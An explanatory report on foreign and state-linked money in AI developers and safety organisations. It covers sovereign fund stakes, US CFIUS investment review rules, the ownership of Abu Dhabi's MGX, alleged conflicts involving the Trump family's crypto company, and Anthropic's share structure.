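# Foreign money in AI labs and the independence of safety-focused organisations

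## Where foreign money enters AI development and AI safety work

Organisations that build AI, and organisations that study or criticise it, raise money from abroad. A Gulf state's investment fund may own shares in an American company that trains AI models, and a wealthy person in one country may fund a charity in another to test those models for dangers. These payments matter for public policy partly because some recipients say their purpose is to reduce the risks of AI, and legislators and the public rely on what those recipients publish.

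An AI lab, or AI developer, is an organisation that trains advanced AI models. Most of the foreign money that reaches the large developers is investment in their shares, so the common phrase "foreign donations to AI labs" is usually inaccurate. Gifts go mainly to nonprofits and universities, usually in far smaller sums.

### Recipients and payers

Commercial developers take by far the most foreign money. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the French company Mistral; and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. All of them sell access to their models and have shareholders. A nonprofit lab has no shareholders and relies on gifts, grants and whatever it can earn. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit foundation now owns part of the business. That stake was worth over $180 billion in February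 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*.

University labs have much smaller budgets than AI developers, and any foreign gifts normally reach them through the university's accounts. Evaluators, such as the Californian nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Campaign groups press for laws, treaties or a halt to development. Some evaluators and campaign groups have foreign donors, though these organisations' budgets are tiny compared with a developer's.

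A safety-focused organisation is one whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI. The term covers organisations as different as Anthropic and a campaign group with a handful of staff. Anthropic describes itself as safety-focused, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026).

Foreign state money comes mainly from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has more than $900 billion in assets, according to Gad's *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has about $580 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). Singapore's Temasek is another such fund.

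MGX, of Abu Dhabi, is harder to label, and "state-linked" is the safer description. Trends MENA names its founding partners as Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023 as a dedicated AI vehicle with a target of more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

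A government can also buy shares in its own name, as Luxembourg has done in Mistral, or through a public investment bank such as France's Bpifrance. It can invest through a company that a state fund controls, such as HUMAIN, PIF's AI business.

Private foreign companies can pay more than any of these. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder, with about 11%, according to Reuters' *ASML becomes biggest Mistral investor in boost to Europe's AI ambitions* (2025). SoftBank of Japan put $30 billion into OpenAI in a single round in 2026. Individuals also hold stakes. The Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal personally owns 0.29% of SpaceX, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO*, which would be worth about $5 billion if the whole company is worth $1.75 trillion. His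 investment company, Kingdom Holding, owns a separate stake.

Private and state money are not always separate, and the names on a list of shareholders don't show the links between them. PIF owns part of Kingdom Holding, as Fortune (2026) noted, so some of the gain on a prince's investment goes to the Saudi state. PIF and Mubadala were also large investors in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a $93 billion technology fund that began in 2017.

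### Donations, grants, shares and contracts

What the payer receives depends on the kind of payment. A donor gets neither ownership nor repayment, but may attach conditions to how the money is used. A grant is a donation for a stated purpose; the recipient usually applies for it and later reports on how it spent the money. An equity investor buys shares, which gain value if the company does and may carry votes. Under a commercial contract, the payer buys a product or service, such as the use of a model or data centre capacity.

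Infosys, an Indian IT services company, donated money to OpenAI in 2015, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit. Vishal Sikka, then chief executive of Infosys, said in February 2026 that the donation was "$3 million or something like that", according to Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026). The figure is one person's recollection after more than ten years, so it indicates only the rough size of the gift.

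ANI's *Vishal Sikka clarifies 2015 proposed investment in OpenAI amid missed opportunity debate* also reports that Sikka called the payment a donation. ANI, an Indian news agency, had asked whether an investment at that time could have multiplied in value. Infosys had acquired nothing that could grow in value, because OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares to sell. But Sikka did have a business reason for giving, since Infosys needed "an AI platform that we could use" and OpenAI planned to build one.

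Compare the sums. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 came to $122 billion, some 40,000 times Sikka's figure.

One payer can also make several kinds of payment to the same developer. Luxembourg's dealings with Mistral began with a strategic partnership that ministers signed on 17 June 2025, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). The partnership made the state a customer, as it includes a contract with the defence ministry to bring AI tools into the work of the armed forces (Mistral AI, *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations*, 2026). Luxembourg also bought shares in September 2026, and Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists it among the new investors.

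HUMAIN's dealings with xAI followed the same order on a larger scale. In November 2025 the two companies agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia and to deploy Grok, xAI's family of models, there. A few months later HUMAIN announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, which it said built on that partnership. In Abu Dhabi, G42, which co-founded MGX, is developing a data-centre campus with OpenAI and other partners at a cost of around $30 billion, according to Hancock, and MGX owns shares in OpenAI. Counting only share purchases would understate how much business these states do with these labs.

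### Why developers need so much capital

Developers sell shares on this scale because they must pay for computing long before it brings in any revenue. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that must first be built and powered. Serving the finished model to users takes more chips. By then the developer is already paying to train the next model, since customers can move to a competitor with a better one.

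When OpenAI (2026) announced its $122 billion round on 31 March, it put its revenue at $2 billion a month, so the round equals about five years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI could also borrow about $4.7 billion from a group of banks, far less than it raised from shareholders. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI raises eye-watering $122B for valuation of $852B* linked the size of the round to the rising cost of computing and to doubts that AI companies' revenue can cover their expenses. SpaceX, which includes xAI, reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), though those figures also cover rockets and satellites.

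Large technology companies are among the few investors that can put billions into one company and then wait years for a return. Some get part of the money back as suppliers. Nvidia sells OpenAI chips, and Amazon sells it cloud computing. Sovereign funds are the other obvious source of such investment. In January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met some of Abu Dhabi's leading state-backed funds while seeking $50 billion or more, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026).

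The funds have their own reasons to invest in AI, since Gulf governments want to depend less on oil. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and that the United Arab Emirates aims for 40% by 2031.

OpenAI's $122 billion round suggests that AI labs can survive without sovereign funds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, which leaves about $12 billion from everyone else. OpenAI said that over $3 billion came from individual investors through banks, so MGX and Temasek shared roughly $9 billion with more than twenty other institutions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) supports this estimate, naming MGX as one of five co-leaders of a final portion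 of about $10 billion. State-linked funds therefore supplied well under a tenth of the round. However, Amazon made $35 billion of its money conditional on a stock-market listing or a technical milestone, and investors who pay at once matter more to a company with bills due than their percentage suggests.

The stock market is another source of capital. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing four days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Sovereign funds can also invest through listings. PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of SpaceX shares before trading began, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

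### State-linked stakes in AI developers

Mistral has both state money and foreign money, which are easy to confuse. Bpifrance, part of the French public sector, took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion round of September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). That is state money but not foreign money, because Mistral is French. Luxembourg's investment is both state and foreign money. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's round of September 2026, fits neither description neatly. It is backed by the European Union, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, and France is a member of the Union.

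The same distinction applies to China. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, announced in March 2025 that it had raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state-owned funds in Hangzhou. When a Chinese public body buys shares in a Chinese developer, the purchase may raise serious questions about state control, but not about foreign influence, because the money is domestic. An American user of the developer's models might well still care about that ownership.

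The table below lists the main state-linked stakes in developers other than Anthropic. Anthropic also has Gulf investors, including QIA since September 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source that Anthropic "had previously ignored". The xAI entries come from Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), and the SpaceX entries come from Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026). "Undisclosed" means that the named source gives no sum for that investor.

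| Developer | Payer | Round or date | Payer's own amount | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | $6.6bn round, October 2024 | Undisclosed | Press report: Trends MENA |
| OpenAI | MGX, as a co-leader | $122bn round, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Company statement: OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Temasek (Singapore) | $122bn round, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Company statement: OpenAI |
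| xAI (US) | QIA (Qatar) and Oman Investment Authority | Series C, December 2024 | Undisclosed | Press report: Hancock |
| xAI | QIA and MGX | $20bn Series E, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Company announcement: Bloomberg |
| xAI | HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Series E, announced February 2026 | $3bn | Payer's press release: HUMAIN |
| SpaceX, including xAI | PIF (Saudi Arabia) | Holding on 30 September 2026 | $23.25bn at market value | Press report on PIF's US shares: Arab News |
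| Mistral (France) | Bpifrance (France: home state) | €1.7bn Series C, September 2025, and €3bn Series D, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Public body's notice and press report: Caisse des Dépôts, Tech.eu |
| Mistral | Luxembourg | €3bn Series D, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Press report: Tech.eu |
| Mistral | Scaleup Europe Fund (EU-backed), as a co-leader | €3bn Series D, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Press reports: Tech.eu, Landauro and Howcroft |
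| Zhipu AI (China) | State-owned funds in Hangzhou (home state) | March 2025 | Undisclosed; the round exceeded 1bn yuan | Company announcement |

HUMAIN's $3 billion is the only entry that shows what a single investor paid, and the figure comes from HUMAIN itself. PIF's $23.25 billion is the market value of its shares in the whole of SpaceX on one day, so it doesn't show what PIF paid or how much of the value comes from AI. Bloomberg pointed out that xAI did not separate debt from shares in its January 2026 round, so some of the investors xAI named may have provided part of their money as loans. MGX appears under both OpenAI and xAI and also has a stake in Anthropic, which competes with both.

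Some foreign holders came to own part of an AI lab without intending to. Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, invested in SpaceX in 2022, before xAI existed. Prince Alwaleed's stake began as a $300 million holding in Twitter, which became SpaceX shares as Musk merged one company into another, according to Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026). The prince's link to the lab was only partly accidental, because Kingdom Holding also invested directly in xAI in the December 2024 funding round, as Hancock reported.

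The Saudi holding in SpaceX shows how much more outsiders can find out once a company has listed. SpaceX's listing documents of May 2026 gave no details of Gulf investors because their stakes fell below the reporting thresholds, though Semafor calculated that even a 1% stake would be worth around $15 billion. After the listing, PIF reported its shares in a quarterly filing to the US securities regulator, and in August Gad put the holding at over 154 million shares, worth $26.34 billion at the end of June.

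At the planned offer price of $135, that many shares would have cost nearly $21 billion, several times the largest order Bloomberg's sources had described. HUMAIN's $3 billion does not obviously make up the difference, so PIF had probably held most of the shares since before the listing. If so, a foreign state owned a little over 1% of the company that controls a leading AI lab, and most people learned of it from a routine form some weeks after the period it covered.

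A 1% stake in an AI lab may give its owner very little say, while a much smaller gift may give its donor a great deal if it pays half the salaries at an evaluator. Assessing such a payment therefore requires knowing, as well as its size, whether the payer can influence what the recipient does or publishes, and whether outsiders could tell if the payer did so.

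## When money counts as foreign, and when governments review it

A payment to an AI lab or safety group can be foreign because the payer is a foreign national, lives abroad, or is controlled by a foreign state. How much this matters to the recipient's government depends largely on whether the country involved is an ally or an adversary. Nationality, residence, control and alliance are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The answers can differ for the same payment, and US laws combine them in different ways.

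### Nationality, residence, state control and alliances

US election law bars foreign nationals from giving to candidates, but it defines them by residence as well as nationality. Under the statute, which appears in FindLaw's *§ 30121. Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, a person who is not a citizen escapes the ban if the United States has admitted that person for permanent residence. The Federal Election Commission, or FEC, calls this the "green card" exception. The arms-export rules leave out permanent residents too, according to eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person*. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its federal regulations.)

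The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of government departments that reviews foreign stakes for national security risk, makes no exception for green-card holders. Its definition of a foreign person, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers any foreign national, company or government, and any organisation that one of them controls or could control. So a French engineer with a green card can donate to a Senate candidate, but CFIUS counts them as a foreign person if they buy an American AI start-up.

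Control matters more to CFIUS than where a company is registered. In one example in the rules, a company is organised abroad and does all its business there, but CFIUS does not regard it as foreign because its ultimate owners are American. A company registered in the United States is foreign if a foreign parent controls it.

CFIUS also relaxes some of its rules for qualifying investors from four close allies, the "excepted" states of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Gulf states are not on this list, though the US government actively seeks their money. An investor from a friendly country may have an owner in an unfriendly one. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a German pharmaceutical company that wanted to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS flagged the deal because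 the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

### Hard cases

Neville Roy Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) classes his giving as foreign influence. The institute is an advocacy group that wants America to lead in AI computing, and some of the nonprofits it criticises oppose new data centres. Singham's money is American by nationality, and election law treats him as a citizen wherever he lives. The Foreign Agents Registration Act has a wider definition of who is foreign, which can include an American domiciled abroad. Showing that the Chinese state controls his giving would require evidence beyond his living in Shanghai.

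The Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gives through two American organisations he founded, the Wyss Foundation and the Berger Action Fund. The Bitcoin Policy Institute puts their combined giving to US nonprofits at roughly $700 million. Both count as American under the arms-export definition if they are incorporated in the United States, but CFIUS would treat them as foreign if Wyss controls them. Neither definition has much practical effect here, because arms-export rules and investment reviews don't cover a foundation's grants to a charity. Whether Wyss could personally give to a candidate depends on whether he has US permanent residence.

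A foreign founder who invests a personal fortune may have no link to a state. Suppose an Estonian who has sold a software company buys shares in an American lab. The buyer is a foreign person to CFIUS, but Estonia's government neither owns nor directs the money, and Estonia is a NATO ally. Using "foreign money" for both this purchase and a sovereign fund's investment hides the most important difference, which is whether a state owns or directs the money. Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding is a less clear case because the Saudi fund PIF owns part of it. Under the CFIUS rules, a state has a "substantial interest" in such an investor only if it holds 49% or more of the votes.

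Money from a Gulf state can also reach a lab through an American venture fund. In a typical fund, a general partner chooses the investments and limited partners supply most of the money. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows a foreign limited partner to sit on the fund's advisory board without bringing its indirect stake under review. This applies only if the general partner is not foreign and manages the fund alone, and the limited partner has no control over the fund and no access to the lab's confidential technical information.

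The state ownership test is just as lenient for funds. When a general partner runs a fund, eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* counts only the state's share of the general partner, however much of the fund's money the state supplied. A Gulf government could therefore provide nearly all the capital of an American-managed fund as a limited partner without having a substantial interest in it. A lab that the fund invests in could truthfully list an American fund among its investors. The legal treatment changes if the limited partner gets confidential technical information or a veto over major investments.

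### Who controls MGX

MGX shows why state control can be hard to establish from ownership alone. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body that sets the emirate's AI policy, announced the fund in March 2024. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting* describes it as a partnership between Mubadala and G42. Unnamed people told The Edge Malaysia at the time that Abu Dhabi's government would supply new capital for MGX's first deals.

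Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited* gives the most detailed account of the ownership, but it is a poor source, an anonymous dossier that mixes references to documents with conspiratorial speculation. It cites a form that MGX filed with the US securities regulator in July 2025 and traces two chains of ownership, one from Abu Dhabi's government through Mubadala and the other from G42. The dossier appears to give each side's stake in MGX's parent company as a range starting at 50%. Both can be right only if each side owns exactly half, which would fit the official description of a partnership.

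If so, Mubadala's half alone would exceed the 49% threshold for a state's interest. CFIUS counts national and subnational governments together, so the threshold applies even though the owner is the government of Abu Dhabi and not the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan has chaired MGX from the start and also chairs the council that created it. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* reports that he chairs G42 and heads the UAE's national security and intelligence. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) gives his title as Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. Anyone who briefs the chairman of MGX about an AI lab is also briefing one of the country's most senior security officials.

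The rest of the leadership comes largely from the two founding companies. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is vice chairman. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting* names four other directors: Jassim Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao, Martin Edelman and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. Xiao is G42's chief executive. Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities* reports that Al Idrissi, who runs MGX, came from Mubadala.

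"State-linked" is a fair description of MGX's ownership, since G42 has private investors, including Microsoft. But when judging influence, it makes sense to treat MGX as state-controlled, because a government council set it up and its chair is a member of the ruling family who holds several government posts. G42's private shareholders may receive part of the profit, but there is little sign that they decide what MGX does.

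### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS dates from 1975, and for most of its history it reviewed deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business. In 2018, Congress extended its powers to some smaller investments. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) records that compulsory filings began that November, with a pilot programme for critical technologies.

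CFIUS first checks that the buyer is a foreign person and the target is a US business, then asks whether the deal could give the buyer control. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. Those matters include selling the main assets, approving the budget, appointing senior managers and setting the policy on confidential technical information. Control has no minimum percentage of votes, but a foreign person who holds 10% or less purely as a passive investor is exempt from this part of the review.

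CFIUS can also review some non-controlling stakes, but only in companies that work with critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data on Americans. Such a company is known as a "TID US business", for technology, infrastructure and data. An AI developer could qualify if its technology is subject to export controls, or if it holds health and financial details that its users type in.

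The investor must also gain at least one of three things, according to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

- access to the company's confidential technical information;
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings or a right to nominate a director;
- a part in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

Some of the regulations' worked examples appear below. They show that the rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. The examples come from eCFR and CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, a copy of the neighbouring rules.

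| Foreign investor's stake | What comes with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of a TID business | Right to observe board meetings | CFIUS can review it |
| 4% of a TID business | Consultation on licensing a critical technology | CFIUS can review it |
| 7%, bought on the open market | Nothing beyond the shares; purely passive | Outside review |
| 7% | Right to end the company's significant contracts | Control |
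| 9% | Veto over dismissing senior executives, among other matters | Control |
| 13% | One of seven board seats | No control, though a board seat in a TID business allows review |
| 20% | A binding promise to stay passive, with minor protections | No control |

The scheme does not cover several kinds of business between a state and a lab. A foreign company does not acquire a US business by building a new American operation or by signing a long-term contract to buy a company's output. Gulf states' contracts with AI developers can therefore be worth far more than their shares without being open to this kind of review. The scheme also does not cover a gift that carries no ownership or decision rights, even if it pays for most of a nonprofit's work.

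### When investors must file

Most filings are voluntary, but investors have a reason to file because CFIUS generally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared. If they do not file, CFIUS can ask about the deal on its own initiative, even after completion.

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* makes filing compulsory in two situations. The rule on state ownership applies when a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. The technology rule has no 25% threshold and applies when the business makes a critical technology that it would need US permission to export to the investor, and the investor gains control or one of the three kinds of access. In either situation, the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal, unless an exemption applies.

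The 25% threshold is far above what sovereign funds hold in the largest American labs. If votes were proportional to shares, reaching it at Anthropic would cost about $241 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation, more than twice MGX's original target for its total assets. The rule might apply to a Gulf fund buying a large part of a start-up, but in practice it has little bearing on OpenAI or Anthropic.

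A fund can put billions of dollars into a very valuable lab and still own only a small percentage. If the fund has no board seat, board observer or special access, CFIUS generally cannot review the stake. The Intercept judged that MGX probably has a small stake in Anthropic and limited influence, because it invested late. MGX, Anthropic and the government have not said whether CFIUS reviewed that stake, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed a review or never needed one.

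An investor can also add to a holding over time. MGX's part in the $122 billion round was its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, according to Aletihad. In one example in the CFIUS rules, an investor with a cleared 4% stake and an observer seat buys another 5% a year later, and the purchase is not a new covered investment because it gives the investor no new rights.

### What CFIUS can do

Parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice leads to a review of up to 45 days and, if concerns remain, an investigation of up to 45 more days. CFIUS can then clear the deal, agree conditions with the parties or refer it to the president, who alone can prohibit it. Typical conditions bar the investor from particular data or technology, reserve certain posts for US citizens or require an outside monitor.

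CFIUS received 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, according to Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026). Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reported that the committee imposed conditions in 12% of notices, the same share as the year before. That is about 25 deals. Presidents made only four decisions across 2024 and 2025, but this understates how often the process stops a deal, because some parties withdraw once they learn of the committee's objections. Kirkland & Ellis found that withdrawals and abandonments increased in 2025.

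### Faster treatment for trusted investors

The Trump administration's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a fast track for reviewing investments from allies and partners. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy expressly included sovereign wealth funds, on condition that they avoid partnering with foreign adversaries. The Treasury then created a Known Investor Program, under which frequent investors answer detailed questions about themselves before they propose a deal.

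The program was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told The National that it should start early in 2027 (*US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year*, 2026). He said officials who already know the investor can concentrate on the terms of the deal. The formal timetable stays the same, and CFIUS says its jurisdiction does too, so the program exempts no one from review.

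The proposed criteria cover an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They do not name eligible countries. This is a sensible way to handle the German company with a Chinese owner, since the company's nationality would not have revealed who owned it. It could also help a Gulf fund whose home state is not on the list of excepted allies. The Treasury keeps the pilot's participants confidential, so it is unknown whether MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority is among them.

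### Classified contracts, and the British and European rules

A company that wants to handle classified US government work faces a separate check for "foreign ownership, control or influence". It must report foreign holdings of 5% or more, well below the level at which CFIUS requires a filing for state ownership. If the government sees a risk, the company must reduce it to get or keep its security clearance. eCFR lists four formal agreements for doing this. A security control agreement suits a foreign shareholder with a board seat but no control, and a special security agreement suits one with control. Both let the shareholder keep representation on the board, while directors with US clearances protect the classified work. Under a voting trust or a proxy agreement, cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares, and the owner keeps little beyond the financial benefit. These last two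 come closer to protecting a company's independence than most CFIUS conditions do, though the government uses them to protect secrets.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government when they pass 25% of the shares or votes in a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Unlike CFIUS, it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that give "material influence". In the European Union, national governments decide whether to allow an investment. The EU's 2019 regulation lets the European Commission and other member states comment on investments from outside the Union, but it did not require every country to have a screening system. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revision that requires one and includes AI among the fields every member must cover. Luxembourg's purchase of shares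 in Mistral would not count as foreign under these EU rules, because Luxembourg and France, where Mistral is based, are both members. None of the three systems would normally require a Gulf fund to report a passive stake of 2% or 3%.

### Security review, independence and the reviewer's own interests

All these systems protect national security. CFIUS can ask whether an investor might obtain a lab's technology or its users' data, but it has no duty to ask whether the lab would delay an embarrassing safety report or stay silent about a government that owns its shares. CFIUS clearance is therefore weak evidence that a developer is independent of its investors. A CFIUS condition may not help either, since an investor barred from the lab's servers can still decline to join the next funding round.

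Investment review also relies on an impartial reviewer. The treasury secretary chairs CFIUS, most of its members are department heads who serve the president, and the president makes the final decision on any deal it refers. Democrats in Congress argue that President Trump cannot be impartial about Emirati money because of his family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial.

The company issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. MGX invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance in 2025, and Ithildin, the anonymous dossier, says that the parties settled the deal in USD1. The choice of token matters because an issuer can invest the dollars that back its coins and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. According to the dossier, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley wrote to MGX and Binance in May 2025 to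 ask whether anyone connected with Trump had influenced the choice.

In another deal, Aryam Investment 1, a company that the dossier links to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly paid $500 million for 49% of the crypto company itself, World Liberty Financial. International Business Times UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026) reported that Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement in 2025. The dossier dates the purchase to four days before the inauguration. MGX is connected to the Trump business through Tahnoon but does not own part of it, because Aryam and MGX are separate companies.

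A staff report by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) made the broader accusation that the family's crypto ventures allow foreign governments to pay the president secretly. The report is partisan and prosecutorial in tone. In November 2026 a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the timing of Aryam's purchase, which came before the administration approved exports of Nvidia's AI chips to the UAE. World Liberty Financial and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Trump confirmed that month that he co-owns the company but said he knew nothing about its Emirati-linked investors.

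No public evidence shows that either deal changed a CFIUS decision, but CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed. If Trump's reply is true, it counts against the idea that he traded favours for the investment. It does not settle the concern about later decisions, because he has now heard about the investors and still co-owns the company.

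## What a foreign funder can gain from an AI developer

Governments review a foreign stake mainly by looking at the rights attached to it, but a funder can also influence a developer without having any. A charter or contract guarantees formal control, which means votes, board seats, vetoes and access to information. Leverage is the ability to penalise the developer for a decision, and a funder has it when the developer hopes for more of its money, uses data centres in its country, sells to its government or is afraid of offending it.

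Control is easier to trace than leverage because it comes from documents that lawyers can read. Leverage may leave no record, since a developer that expects to lose an investor over a plan can drop the plan before anyone complains.

### Votes, board seats, vetoes and information

Shareholders elect directors, and directors appoint the chief executive, so an owner with most of the votes can eventually replace the management. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) describes a case in which a state may have abused that power. The Kuwait Investment Office was the majority owner of Grupo Torras, a Spanish conglomerate. After the conglomerate collapsed, critics accused the office of taking $300 million from its reserves for political payments during the first Gulf War, mainly for public relations to win support for the war effort. No foreign state owns close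 to a majority of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

A board seat lets a smaller investor vote on major decisions and see confidential plans. Sovereign funds rarely take seats abroad. Bortolotti and colleagues found that these funds appointed directors in 6.74% of their foreign investments, while comparable private investors did so in 29.46%. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) took seats in about a tenth of its deals, and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala took none in its 16 deals. No Gulf fund is publicly known to have a director at OpenAI or Anthropic.

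A veto lets an investor block a decision but not make one. Investors in private companies often negotiate a collective veto over a sale of the business or a new class of shares. Company law can also give a class of shareholders a separate vote on changes that would damage their rights. In both cases, a fund that holds a small part of the class can block a decision only if many other investors agree. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund holds its own veto at a leading American lab or has blocked a lab's decision.

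A state that never votes its shares can still benefit from information, because its fund could pass technical plans to companies at home. In 2007 an Abu Dhabi state company bought 8.1% of AMD, an American chipmaker with defence contracts, and critics raised the possibility of industrial espionage. AMD answered that the deal involved no information with national-security implications. The law professors Gilson and Milhaupt later wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance* that nobody could point to a reported case of a sovereign fund using its influence to obtain technology or other strategic favours. That is some reassurance, but it dates from 2008, and a successful leak would be hard to detect.

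*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the contracts Anthropic published before its stock-market listing. Such agreements usually entitle larger investors to regular financial accounts while a company is private. That right usually ends when the company lists and has to publish its accounts.

### Anthropic's share classes

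Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one was for sale to the public. The structure separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

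| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and ordinary investors | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
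| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that general votes elect three of the seven directors on Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects the other four. This newsletter article credits a bot as co-author, but it matches Anthropic's own filing on the voting rights. The trustees choose their own successors, so investors do not elect them, and Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested.

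In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Either way, control would stay with insiders or trustees rather than pass to outside investors.

The sovereign funds QIA and MGX are financial investors and do not supply Anthropic with chips or cloud computing, so they most likely hold Class A shares, which carry votes.

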